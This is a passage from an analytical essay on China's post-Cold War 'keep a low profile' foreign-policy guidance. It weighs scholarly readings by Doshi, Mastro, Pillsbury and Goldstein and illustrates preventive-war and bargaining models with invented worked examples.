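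Both camps were arguing mostly about how strong China was. One side thought it strong enough to stop lying low and the other thought it still too poor, and neither position makes sense if modesty is a permanent virtue. Even Zhu, who links the guidance to Aristotle's mean and the Confucian middle way and suggests that other countries might adopt it, writes that China must hold to it now and "for a considerable historical period". He ties it to China's present stage of socialism and its means as a developing country. Yang's line about the wind in one's sails is unusual in the debate because it doesn't depend on China's weakness.

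Most participants expected something between keeping the guidance and dropping it. In *Lying Low No More?*, Dingding Chen and Jianwei Wang (2011) traced how the guidance had evolved and why it had become disputed, and concluded that it would continue as a national strategy, though some modifications were highly likely. This forecast is hard to score because much depends on how large a change would count as a modification. Some commentators had already taken Hu's July 2009 speech as a departure from the guidance, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy*, while Yang quoted the same speech as proof that the guidance continued.

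Qin Yaqing, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, later argued that China does not have to choose between keeping a low profile and striving for achievement. *Continuity through Change* (Qin, 2014) argues against Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, who had called for a diplomacy that changes with conditions (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Qin says that Yan, in line with Western thinking, sorts things into opposites, one of which must defeat the other. Chinese thinking, he says, follows *zhongyong*, the middle way, in which opposites complete each other. A low profile and striving for achievement are therefore two parts of one policy, and the skill lies in knowing when to use each. Qin finds the same priorities, above all economic development, in the speeches of Hu, Xi and their foreign ministers, and he expects more continuity than change until at least 2050.

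Qin's account explains why officials add words to the formula and never remove any. But his defence of continuity somewhat weakens the case for lasting modesty, because he says himself that the middle way does not always require a low profile. Nearly any mixture of quiet and assertive acts would fit it. His evidence is also mainly what leaders say in public, which does not settle what they intend. And if Chinese people do not think in opposites, it is odd that a leading scholar in Beijing did.

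### Conduct that would bear it out

China's quiet behaviour in the early 1990s cannot show whether the low profile was meant to last, because China was then too weak to do much else. Yang's own image suggests the right test. If the low profile was a lasting principle, China should have kept it after becoming strong enough to drop it, even on questions where it would have benefited from dropping it.

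Dai's essay makes several promises that can be checked. The promise to form no alliances is easy to verify, but it is also easy to keep, so keeping it is weak evidence. The promise on arms is vaguer, because Dai says only that China will not join an arms race or spend "heaps of money on weaponry", which leaves room for a great deal of spending. The promise on disputes is the most useful. Dai says that China prefers to put difficult disputes aside until conditions are ripe, and to leave some to later generations. This alone fits deferral just as well. The modest reading would gain support if China grew much stronger and still shelved its disputes on the old terms, or settled them on terms it might have accepted when weak.

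Dai's promises have important exceptions. He names three core interests on which Beijing says it will not compromise: the political system under the Communist Party; sovereignty, territorial integrity and national unity; and "the basic guarantee" for economic and social development. Dai, like Deng, openly makes an exception of Taiwan. He refuses to renounce force there, so pressure on the island is not evidence against his promises. A list of core interests that grew with China's power would count against them, and the last item could cover almost anything. Kawashima Shin (2011), a Japanese historian of Chinese diplomacy, observed that in 2010 Beijing applied the term core interest to the South China Sea and then stopped using it there once the quarrel over the Senkaku islands broke out, which struck him as contrived.

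Some of the conduct that outsiders called assertive is consistent with the diplomats' view. The Hoover Institution's catalogue of Western complaints from 2009 and 2010 includes obstruction at the Copenhagen climate conference, resistance to sanctions on Iran and refusal to let the currency rise sharply. These are mostly refusals, and a country focused on its own development might well have made them all. The several militarised border disputes that Buzan lists, and the relations bordering on enmity with Japan, Vietnam and India, are more damaging to the diplomats' view. So is Takahara's report that the ambassadors' conference of July 2009 instructed diplomats to do more to build strategic footholds around China's periphery, as well as to keep a low profile.

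## The view that it hid a plan to displace the United States

The instruction to build strategic footholds, which Takahara reports, fits the view that the low profile was cover for something else better than the view that it was modesty. Rush Doshi, an American political scientist who joined the staff of the National Security Council in 2021, makes the most careful case for the first view in *The long game* (Doshi, 2021). He argues that since the end of the Cold War China has tried to displace the United States as the leading power, at first in Asia and later worldwide, and that it followed the low-profile guidance during the first stage of this effort, from 1989 to 2008. Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, had made a much stronger claim in 2015, and Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American specialist on the Chinese military, made a somewhat weaker one in 2018.

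### How Doshi reads Party documents

Doshi defines a grand strategy as a state's theory of how to reach its strategic goals, which its leaders hold deliberately and pursue by coordinating military, economic and political means. He thinks most great powers never manage such coordination. Before crediting China with a grand strategy, he therefore looks for concepts in authoritative texts, institutions that can coordinate the state's tools, and conduct that fits the texts.

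He thinks the Communist Party has the institutions for such a plan because it is centralised and can put national interests above narrower ones. Yamazaki's account of the mid-1990s makes this less obvious. If the Foreign Ministry needed a maxim of Deng's to hold back the army, the Party was not coordinating the two very well at the time.

Doshi gathered memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese shopping sites, then digitised them to trace phrases across decades. He says no master document contains the whole strategy, so he relies on the Party's own ranking of its statements, which puts the line (*luxian*) first, then the guideline (*fangzhen*), then the policy (*zhengce*). At his book launch, transcribed in Brookings' *The Long Game* (2021), he added that a strategic guideline presumably outranks the diplomatic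 and military ones, and that the Party has changed it only a few times. He takes the low profile to be the strategic guideline the Party adopted right after the Cold War.

He also sorts his sources into five types by authority. Jackie Deal, a defence analyst on the launch panel, gave the example that a speech for Chinese officials counts for more than one for foreigners. Most of the diplomats' evidence therefore ranks towards the bottom, since Dai Bingguo was writing partly to reassure China's neighbours and Yang Wenchang was writing in a newspaper. Jiang Zemin's 1998 address to the ambassadors ranks far higher.

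Jude Blanchette, a China analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, admired the documents but worried about how anyone chooses among them. One researcher could find support for cooperation and open markets in the same leaders' speeches where another found something much darker. He cited Xi Jinping's assurance to foreign visitors in 2017 that China's model was meant only for China. Blanchette didn't believe it and assumed Doshi wouldn't either, but he wanted an explicit reason for discounting it.

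Ranking sources by audience is a decent answer to Blanchette, but a leader has to manage insiders too. Jiang warned ministers and provincial chiefs that Western forces hoped to use China's entry into the World Trade Organization to overthrow the Party. He was also asking sceptics to accept painful concessions, and a suspicious tone would have helped him persuade them.

It is also doubtful that the low profile initially held the rank Doshi gives it. Jiang's 1998 speech and Hu Jintao's 2006 speech support his description fairly well. The evidence for 1989 to 1992 consists only of the scattered reports that Yamazaki collected and Deng's published advice to stay calm, which does not mention weakening the United States.

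### Why the strategy would follow American power

In Doshi's theory, a leading state can control others by forcing them, offering them inducements, or persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising power still subject to this control cannot replace the leader, so it must first weaken the control, which Doshi calls blunting. It can then build the same kinds of control over its neighbours, and only after that try to do so worldwide.

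In Doshi's theory, a rising power changes strategy when its estimate of the leader changes. *China's Grand Strategy*, Mastro's (2022) review of Doshi's book, reduces the theory to two variables, the power gap between the two states and the threat the rising power sees. In the 1980s China saw a large gap and little threat, so it accommodated Washington. After 1989 it still saw a large gap but now a serious threat, so it turned to blunting. In Doshi's account, the gap seemed to narrow after the 2008 financial crisis, and China turned to building.

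The change of mood after 1989 is well documented. During the 1980s the United States and China worked together against the Soviet Union, and Washington allowed a sale that gave China an aircraft carrier's hull to study. In the summer of 1989, some months before Brent Scowcroft's December visit to Beijing, Bush sent him there in secret. Deng told him that the United States had been too deeply involved in the protests and that it was up to Washington to repair relations, according to *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong* (Paul, 2021). Many Chinese observers then expected Iraq to bog the Americans down as Vietnam had, but Iraq, whose weapons were much like China's, lost quickly. The Soviet collapse removed the enemy that had brought Washington and Beijing together. According to Doshi, Chinese leaders now saw the United States as their main adversary.

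Deng gave his three maxims about staying calm in September 1989, before the Gulf War and more than two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so neither event can have caused them. Yamazaki's sceptical research fits Doshi's theory better than the traditional story does. If the phrase first appeared in print in May 1991, that was about three months after Iraq's defeat, when Doshi's theory would predict a new guideline.

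Doshi's best evidence against the diplomats is the reason leaders gave for the guidance. They tied it to "multipolarity" and "the international balance of forces", which Doshi (2021), in *Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, calls euphemisms for the balance between Chinese and American power. If officials were to lie low because that balance was unfavourable, the reason would no longer apply once it improved. This is hard to reconcile with Dai's promise that the policy would last a thousand years.

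David Edelstein, a scholar of international relations at Georgetown University, asked at the launch why China's conduct should be explained entirely by American power. He thought China's growing wealth and military strength in these years might explain it without reference to Washington. He also wondered why the American troubles in Iraq and Afghanistan had not changed China's course. Doshi had said earlier in the event that grand strategies change slowly, and only in response to a sharp shock. In his account, the wars of the 1990s and the response to the attacks of September 2001 confirmed that America was strong, and 2008 was the first big shock in the other direction. This is plausible, but the theory needs a rule for telling in advance which setbacks count as shocks.

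### What blunting consisted of

Doshi's military evidence starts with a puzzling change in what China bought. In the 1980s its navy was moving towards sea control, or holding a stretch of water for one's own use. After 1989 it turned to sea denial, which only stops an enemy from using the water. China put off aircraft carriers and invested in weapons that cost much less than the ships they threatened. It eventually had the world's largest stock of naval mines, largest submarine fleet, and first anti-ship ballistic missile. Party and military writers said that China would catch up in some areas and not others, and would build "whatever the enemy fears".

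Many analysts date this programme to the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996, when China's forces were plainly weak against American carriers. Doshi dates the main decisions to soon after the Gulf War. If he is right, China was arming against the United States before the crisis gave it an obvious reason, and while most Americans thought relations were fairly good.

Mastro agrees that China concentrated on keeping American forces out, but thinks Doshi's choice of three weapons is too neat. China also wanted destroyers to attack other ships, and between 2000 and 2010 it added them while its submarine fleet shrank. It improved its air defences and its anti-satellite weapons, one of which it tested in 2007. She also asks why China did not build many more nuclear warheads, since nothing would do more to keep an enemy away. These points don't refute Doshi, but the destroyers weaken his contrast between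 cheap denial and the expensive surface fleet that he dates to after 2008.

His economic evidence concerns China's exposure to American pressure. The 1989 sanctions had shown how much China depended on the American market, capital and technology. Congress could also threaten each year to withdraw most-favoured-nation status, which gave China the low tariffs that most trading partners enjoy. Losing it would have done serious damage. China kept its ties and sought permanent normal trade relations, which would end the annual review. It used negotiations in the World Trade Organization and in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a regional trade forum, to get them. Its leaders did so even though some of them thought open trade might bring down the Party.

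The political evidence is the most interesting because it concerns acts that looked friendly but had an unfriendly purpose. China at first opposed joining regional organisations, then reversed itself. According to Doshi, Beijing feared that Washington would turn APEC or the ASEAN Regional Forum into the core of an Asian NATO. It joined to slow them down, to use their rules to limit American freedom of action, and to reassure neighbours who might otherwise side with the United States. It also put effort into the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body founded in 2001 with Russia and Central Asian states that excluded the United States.

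Yamazaki explained the turn to regional bodies partly as a way to restrain the army, and Qian Qichen explained it as a way to promote growth. One ministry could have had all three motives, but only the one Doshi proposes involves concealment. His case here depends heavily on the internal texts, because a government that joins a forum and slows its progress may be hostile to it or may just dislike binding commitments, as many South-East Asian governments do.

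Doshi's case is stronger when the military, economic and political evidence is taken together. China changed course in all three areas within a few years, and each change reduced the United States' ability to hurt it in some way. Unrelated bureaucratic decisions would be less likely to produce this pattern. This is good evidence that China's leaders feared American power and worked to reduce their exposure to it. For this to have been a plan to displace the United States, they must also have wanted to take its place.

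### Mastro's smaller claim and Pillsbury's larger one

In *The Stealth Superpower*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Mastro (2018) agrees with the diplomats that Chinese leaders are telling the truth when they say they don't want America's position at the top of the world. She thinks they have no interest in a global network of alliances or in keeping troops thousands of miles from home. But she thinks they do want complete dominance in the Indo-Pacific, and enough power elsewhere to stop Washington when they need to. In her phrase, China is trying to "displace, rather than replace" the United States.

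Mastro describes a method of growing without provoking anyone. Countries judge a rival's intentions partly from the size and type of its forces, so China built economic and political power first and put off building up its military. Around 2000 its ships could not sail safely much beyond sight of the coast, its pilots flew poorly at night or over water, and its nuclear missiles still used outdated liquid fuel. It sought influence in places that Washington neglected, such as Africa and Central Asia, and in areas with weak or missing rules, such as the internet. It supported the existing order where that served its interests and undermined it elsewhere, which left observers unsure what it wanted. She thinks its leaders kept this ambiguity on purpose.

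China's delay in modernising its military is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Mastro traces the delay to Deng's "four modernisations", the 1970s programme that put defence last, after agriculture, industry and science. The United States was then becoming a partner against the Soviet Union, so deceiving it about China's plans for Asia was hardly the reason defence came last. China was poor and needed steel and fertiliser, which was reason enough. The delay may have reassured Washington later, and Chinese leaders may have welcomed that, but this doesn't show that they delayed in order to reassure it.

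In *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, Pillsbury goes much further, claiming that China has followed a secret strategy since 1949 to replace the United States as the global superpower within a century. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon*, he argues that a group of Chinese hardliners ran a deception campaign that convinced Western strategists of China's good intentions. The book was a bestseller, and Donald Trump later described Pillsbury as the leading authority on China.

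| | Pillsbury | Doshi | Mastro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1949 | 1989 to 1991 | No single date; the military delay goes back to the 1970s |
| What China wants | To replace the United States as sole superpower | To displace American leadership in Asia, then worldwide by 2049 | To dominate the Indo-Pacific and be able to resist Washington elsewhere |
| Planning | One secret plan from the start | Successive strategies, each tied to a view of American power | Improvisation towards more freedom of action |
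| Main evidence | Personal experience and anecdote, according to Doshi | Party texts matched against conduct | Conduct, with some remarks by officials |

Reviewers criticized Pillsbury's thesis. Mattis (2015), in *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception*, thought the evidence too vague to show that China had hostile intentions or hid them. McKinney (2016), in *Michael Pillsbury's China Nightmare*, mocked the idea that wanting to be rich, strong and respected is a secret. Doshi calls the thesis overstated and says that at key points Pillsbury relies on his own authority. In support, Doshi cites a 2019 article by Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, who called the foundations of Trump's China policy "shaky", and a 2018 essay by Blanchette on Pillsbury's footnotes. Their objection is to the sources, because a reader cannot check a private conversation, and a footnote helps only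 if the document behind it supports the claim.

Pillsbury's defenders could reply that a secret plan leaves no public documents, and that someone with decades of contact with Chinese officers might know things that were never published. But they could say the same if there were no evidence at all. The reply also fits badly with Doshi's finding that the Party writes down its guidance at length and passes it to officials who must act on it. A hundred-year plan would have had to survive the alliance with Moscow and the break with it, the Cultural Revolution, and the years of cooperation with Washington. Doshi's account avoids this problem because he dates the rivalry from 1989 and lets the strategy change.

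### Whether missiles can reveal a motive

Edelstein pointed out that many scholars see the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself unintentionally frighten the other. On this reading, China bought missiles and submarines because it had watched the United States destroy an army much like its own. Paul, then an analyst at the Quincy Institute, which favours American restraint, reads blunting this way too. He thinks Doshi's framework is sound and that China saw the American-led order as its principal threat, but he describes strengthening one's defences as what anyone does when feeling insecure.

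A little probability makes the difficulty plain. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence if China aimed to displace) ÷ P(evidence if China only wanted to be safe)

Suppose China had a 95 per cent chance of buying these weapons if it planned to displace the United States, and a 90 per cent chance if it was merely frightened. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would raise the probability of a plan from 50 per cent to about 51 after seeing the purchases. The figures are invented, but any two high probabilities would give much the same result. Joining trade bodies and slowing regional ones are also weak evidence of a plan, since a frightened state would do both.

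Doshi's best candidate for evidence that China was hiding an ambition, and not only acting out of fear, is its delay in building aircraft carriers. He says China postponed a fleet that could hold distant islands and intervene in neighbouring countries because it would have been vulnerable to the Americans and would have unsettled the region. A state that only wants to keep others out does not need such a fleet, so postponing it suggests that leaders had an ambition they were not yet ready to pursue.

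But Doshi himself says the navy was already moving towards holding distant waters in the 1980s, when China did not regard the United States as an enemy. That ambition probably had more to do with disputed islands, which China wanted whether or not the Americans were in Asia. The carriers are evidence that China put something off, but much weaker evidence that what it put off was displacing the United States.

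Mastro raises the same doubt in her review. Deng, Jiang and Hu all indicated that China's strategy would change when the balance of power did, but this doesn't show that they had already chosen what would come next. She suggests instead that China wanted "strategic space", meaning enough power to decide later how to use it. She compares this to feeling for the stones while crossing a river, a maxim about economic reform that Deng made popular. Her reading explains the conditional promises in the Party texts without assuming that the leaders had already settled on a goal. It is also hard to test, because a government that keeps its options open will look rather like one that is hiding its choice.

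Doshi takes his method from Eyre Crowe, a British diplomat who asked in 1907 whether Germany was following a grand design or acting without a clear plan, and who settled on a cautious version of the first view. Historians still disagree about whether Crowe was right. China's motive may not matter much to an American admiral, since a missile that drives his ships away from Taiwan does so whatever China intended. A military planner can prepare for the worse case without settling the question, but anyone who claims that China concealed a plan has to show that there was one.

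Paul most sharply criticises the global part of Doshi's argument, calling it "overstated and imprecise". Xi has said that China is moving closer to the centre of the world stage, and some Chinese scholars write of surpassing the United States. Paul doesn't think these statements show that China wants to be the only superpower. In 2021 China had one treaty ally and one overseas base, while the United States had dozens of allies and hundreds of installations. China spent about a third as much as the United States on its military. Central banks held 59 per cent of their reserves in dollars and 2.5 per cent in renminbi.

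These figures damage Doshi's case less than Paul suggests, because a weak country can have large ambitions, and the idea of biding one's time supposes that it does. Paul's objection to the quotations is stronger. Doshi cites Zhang Yunling, a senior and fairly liberal Chinese academic who expected China to rank first in overall strength by about 2050, and a 2017 Xinhua editorial that forecast a return to the top of the world. But both quotations date from 2017 or later, when China was far stronger and its leader had adopted a bolder line, so they cannot show what Deng or Jiang wanted in the 1990s.

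### What China concealed

Doshi's evidence shows that China went without some capabilities for a while, not that it hid its capabilities on any large scale. By Mastro's description, China had little strength to hide in 2000, and a navy that builds the weapons its enemy fears needs the enemy to know about at least some of them. As Doshi says, choosing mines over carriers made the build-up less conspicuous. But it was not secret, since American analysts were writing about these weapons throughout the period.

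The case that China concealed its aims is stronger than the case that it planned to displace the United States. Party leaders seem to have regarded the United States as their main adversary while telling Americans that they wanted good relations, and they seem to have joined regional bodies partly to obstruct them. Governments often do this, and Deng told Scowcroft directly that he blamed Washington. It was still concealment, which is inconsistent with the view that the guidance meant only modesty. But a settled intention to take America's place remains unproven for the years before 2008. The open statements of ambition came later, and Xinhua published them.

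China publicly refused leadership, and Doshi argues that the refusal was tactical and would end when the balance of power shifted. Mastro thinks the refusal was never complete, because China set up a forum with African states in 2000 and another with Arab states in 2004, and in 2002 reached an agreement with the ASEAN countries on the South China Sea on terms that suited it. Doshi answers that China gave these bodies much less institutional weight than the development bank it launched in the 2010s. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the difference between blunting and building one of degree.

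Territorial disputes are the clearest case of something China postponed openly. Deng publicly put off the Senkaku dispute, and Hu still spoke of shelving disputes in 2006, three years before he called for more offensive moves. Because China never hid its claims, it could only have hidden when it meant to press them, and its leaders may not have known when that would be.

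## The view that waiting was the sensible choice for a weak state

A weak country that expects to grow stronger has a reason to put off its quarrels, even if it has no plan for what comes afterwards. Goldstein (2020), whose account of China's reassuring diplomacy Buzan disputed, briefly takes this view in *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping* (*International Security*). He treats the low profile as a reasonable response to weakness. Other political scientists, most of them not writing about China, have worked out when a rising power gains by waiting and when a stronger one will refuse to let it wait.

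### Too small to worry about

Goldstein thinks China has had a single grand strategy since 1992, to regain its place as an advanced country and a great power. Its leaders call this goal national rejuvenation and have pursued it through different approaches. Goldstein takes the distinction between a strategy and the approaches to it from the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who described American containment of the Soviet Union as one strategy that each president from Truman to Carter practised differently. The low profile was China's first approach, and Goldstein dates it only from 1992 to 1995. He thinks that before 1992 the Party was too busy reasserting control at home to take up a new strategy abroad.

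In his explanation, China could become wealthy, and eventually powerful, only by joining the international economy, and the richer countries could have kept it out. If China kept a low profile, they would accommodate it because they could see that it was too far behind to threaten any major power. In 1992 China's economy was the tenth largest in the world and 6.6 per cent of the size of America's. Dennis Blasko, an American expert on the Chinese army, rated that army behind the Iraqi one that the United States had just beaten.

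Goldstein argues that in these circumstances China could reasonably expect other countries to think about what they would earn from trading with China and investing there (their absolute gains). They had little reason to worry that China was gaining more than they were and might one day use the difference against them (relative gains).

This account doesn't require China to have hidden anything, since anyone could look up the size of its economy. It also doesn't require a plan to displace the United States. Rejuvenation is a large ambition, but Chinese nationalists had been announcing it since the nineteenth century.

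Goldstein has less direct evidence for what the leaders were thinking. He concedes that scholars lack the documents they would need because Chinese elite politics is secretive, and he puts most weight on China's circumstances. His account is therefore largely a reconstruction of what sensible leaders in China's position would have thought. Deng's talks of 1989 and 1990 give it some support, because he said in them that development required peace abroad.

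The argument about other governments is weaker. A country can be harmless today and still be growing quickly. The gap in 1992 was also a good deal smaller than 6.6 per cent suggests when measured by what money buys in each country. Even on Goldstein's figure, an economy growing at 10 per cent a year would catch one growing at 3 per cent in a little over 40 years, which is within a defence ministry's planning horizon. Goldstein says that by 1996 other countries were already acting on what they expected China to become.

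### Why a promise is not enough

The American political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of what an established power might do if it can see a rival's growth coming. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) begins with the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the first side would win with probability *p*, and the two sides would lose *a* and *b* by fighting, measured as shares of the total, both prefer any division that gives the first side a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such a division always exists, provided that the thing in dispute can be split and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

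Fearon then asks why states still fight, and gives two main answers. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, which is the one that threatens a rising power.

In Fearon's model the rising power makes a demand in every period, and the established power either accepts it or goes to war. Once the rising power is stronger it will demand more, because it can. It might sincerely wish to promise otherwise, but nobody can enforce the promise. The most it can do is to concede everything now. If that is not enough to make up for the worse terms to come, the established power does better by fighting while it still has the advantage. Fearon shows that it attacks when

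δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising power's chances of winning now and later, *b* is the established power's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one.

In this model, the established power fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later. The two sides understand each other, and the established power does not expect the rising power to attack it. Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there in return for being left alone, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that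 fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

Fearon also argues that a rising power may avoid an attack without relying on trust if it can give away or limit the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way, since a state that gained land was expected to let its rivals gain some too. This option did not suit Deng, because economic growth was the whole purpose of his policy.

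Robert Powell, another American political scientist, shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too fast. It must break down if the shift within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In one version, war destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. The established power then attacks if the rising power's chance of winning jumps by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a jump of about 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, no jump is large enough.

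On this reasoning, China was fairly safe in 1992. It was growing fast, but it was so far behind the United States that its chance of winning a war between them could not have changed much from one year to the next.

### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows what waiting gets a rising power. It follows Fearon's rule that the rising power makes the demands.

In each of two periods, the two states divide a prize worth 1. A war ends the game. The winner takes the whole prize for every remaining period, and each side loses 0.1 for each of those periods. The rising power would win a war in the first period with probability 0.3. In the second period, when both states know whether it is a slow or a fast riser, that probability is 0.6 if it is slow and 0.8 if it is fast.

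If the established power attacks now, it has a 0.7 probability of winning a prize worth 2 and loses 0.2 by fighting, so its expected gain is 1.2. The rising power's expected gain from the same war is 0.4.

If there is no war in the first period, the rising power sets the terms in the second and leaves the established power only what it could get by fighting then. The established power gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 against a slow riser, which takes 0.7, and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 against a fast riser, which takes 0.9.

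The rising power can therefore offer the established power at most the whole of the first prize, plus whatever is left to it in the second period. What happens depends on what the established power believes:

| Chance that the rising power is fast | Most the established power can expect from peace | What it gets by attacking now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.2 | Peace, and the rising power keeps 0.1 of the first prize |
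| 25% | 1.25 | 1.2 | Peace, and the rising power keeps 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 | The established power is indifferent |
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.2 | War |

Where there is peace, the rising power acts much as it would under the low-profile guidance. If its strength stayed at 0.3, it could demand 0.4 in each period, but because it is growing, it has to settle for 0.1 or less in the first. It does this even in the top row, where the established power knows exactly how strong the rising power will become, so the restraint doesn't depend on hiding anything.

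In the top row, a slow riser whose future is known gets 0.1 and then 0.7, or 0.8 in all. A state that never grew would get 0.4 twice, which is also 0.8. The totals match because the established power cuts the riser's early share by as much as its later share will rise. Waiting is still better for the rising power than being attacked, which would leave it with 0.4, but under this rule it gains from growing only if the established power underestimates how fast it will grow.

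This result depends on who makes the demands. In Powell's version the established power makes the offers, and it gives the rising power only enough to stop it fighting. With the same numbers, the rising power gets nothing in the first period, and in the second it gets 0.5 if it is slow and 0.7 if it is fast. The established power would get 1.3 from peace even with a fast riser, more than the 1.2 it would get from war, so it doesn't attack. It would attack only if the rising power's later chance of winning were above 0.9. A state that never grew would get 0.4 over the two periods, so under this rule growing leaves a state better off even when everyone expects it.

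Powell's rule is probably closer to China's situation in the early 1990s, when Beijing was asking for low tariffs on its goods and Congress was deciding every year whether to keep them. Under either rule, the rising power takes little at first and much more later.

### The deal that a fast riser would refuse

If the two states could sign a treaty that fixed the division in both periods, and an outside authority would enforce it, then under Fearon's rule the established power would accept no less than 1.2, since it could get that by attacking. The two prizes are worth 2 together, so the treaty could give the rising power at most 0.8.

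Suppose the established power thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the rising power is fast. If the rising power waits, it keeps 0.05 in the first period. A fast riser then takes 0.9, for a total of 0.95, and a slow riser takes 0.7, for a total of 0.75. A fast riser would therefore rather wait than sign the deal, while a slow riser would rather sign if the deal gives it more than 0.75.

A slow riser loses when others suspect it might be rising fast. Averaged over the 25 and 75 per cent chances, waiting is worth exactly 0.8 to the rising power, so whatever a fast riser gains from the uncertainty is offset, on average, by what a slow riser loses. A slow riser therefore has a good reason to want its true prospects known.

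If only fast risers refuse a fair and binding deal, the established power will treat refusal as proof of a fast rise and attack, which leaves the rising power with 0.4. A fast riser that foresaw this would sign too, and get 0.8. There would therefore be no deferral if binding deals were available.

In practice no one can enforce such a treaty, so it is hard to tell from a refusal to sign which kind of riser a state is. Both kinds would break the treaty in the second period, because even the slow riser could then get 0.7 by making a new demand. A state may refuse only because it recognises that the other side wouldn't believe its promise. It may also refuse because the offer is bad, since a slow riser would turn down anything worth less than 0.75.

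China signed an agreement on part of its border with the Soviet Union in May 1991, while it was still under some Western sanctions, but at sea it preferred to leave disputes to later generations. If refusing to settle is evidence of what a state expects, the evidence is strongest for the islands, where China's position was weakest and a stronger navy would make the most difference. But Japan, which controlled the Senkaku islands, wasn't offering a settlement either, and its official position was that there was nothing to settle.

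### Hiding strength from an enemy

In the worked example, the rising power can benefit from uncertainty about its growth. A state may also want to hide the strength it already has, as China once did on a very large scale.

In the autumn of 1950 American and allied troops under the United Nations flag were advancing into North Korea, and China wanted to stop them. In late November their command estimated that China had no more than about 70,000 troops in Korea, compared with more than 440,000 of its own. China had actually moved in more than 300,000. They marched at night over mountain roads and hid by day. Any unit that had to move in daylight was under orders to stand still whenever an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to finish the war by Christmas, and the Chinese counterattack shattered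 it.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) examines China's entry into the Korean War. The puzzle is why China hid its troops if it wanted to deter the Americans, since deterrence works only if the other side knows about your army. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling had remarked that an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the United Nations command to stop where it was.

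In Slantchev's model, the first player may be weak or strong and demands a share of a prize. The second player either accepts or goes to war, and can pay to mobilise more forces before fighting. Mobilising is worth the cost only against a strong opponent. Suppose, with invented figures, that mobilising costs 0.2 and cuts a strong opponent's chance of winning by 0.3 and a weak one's by 0.1. The second player then mobilises only if it thinks its opponent is more likely strong than weak.

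A strong first player therefore wants to look strong to get good terms, but if there is going to be a war, it wants to look weak so that the other side doesn't prepare. Slantchev finds that it sometimes makes the same small demand a weak player would. It then gets worse terms if the other side accepts, but an easier war if the other side refuses.

Slantchev's argument implies that an established power shouldn't take modest demands as proof of weakness. But he built his model partly to explain the Korean case, so the case illustrates the argument without testing it.

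It also fits 1950 better than 1992. Feigning weakness is useful to a state that is strong and thinks it may soon have to fight. By the measures Goldstein gives, China was weak after the Gulf War, and Deng was trying to avoid fights altogether, so he would have had little to gain from surprise on a battlefield. The thing outsiders could seriously misjudge was how fast China would grow, and Deng tended to boast a little about that, as when he told his Thai visitor about steel and satellites.

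A low profile also has a drawback that the proverb leaves out. Fearon points out that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. If other states don't know how strong it is, they will offer it the terms they would offer a weak state.

### When the growth itself is secret

In Fearon's model of preventive war, and in the worked example, power shifts by itself. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that large and rapid shifts rarely happen this way. They argue that most result from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If the other side can see the choice perfectly, there is peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investment. If the investment might go undetected, the government is tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may attack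 without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

The worked example shows how this happens if the rising power can freely choose its own pace. If everyone can see the choice, it rises slowly, because that gives it 0.8, while a fast rise would provoke an attack and leave it with 0.4. If nobody can see the choice and the established power trusts it to rise slowly, it can keep 0.1 in the first period, rise quickly in secret, and take 0.9 in the second, for a total of 1.0. The established power can work out that the rising power would be tempted to do this, so it has no reason to trust it and attacks. The rising power then gets 0.4 from war instead of the 0.8 it would have got from peace if its choice had been visible.

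The outcome is less stark if building up in secret is expensive. In the example, a cost above 0.2 would make a secret build-up pointless, and the established power could relax.

If Debs and Monteiro are right, the two halves of "hide your strength, bide your time" work against each other. A state can bide its time only if the established power feels safe enough not to act, and a reputation for hiding things makes that power feel less safe. A state can suffer for this reputation even when it has nothing to hide. In 2003, for example, the United States led an invasion of Iraq that it justified by citing weapons programmes that inspectors afterwards failed to find.

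A rising power following a strategy of deferral would do better to keep its growth in plain view. China did this with its economy, since it wanted foreign investors to notice, but it was less open about its armed forces. This difference matters because a government can defend factories and ports as a way of getting richer, while a secret weapon is harder to explain as harmless.

### How well the logic fits China

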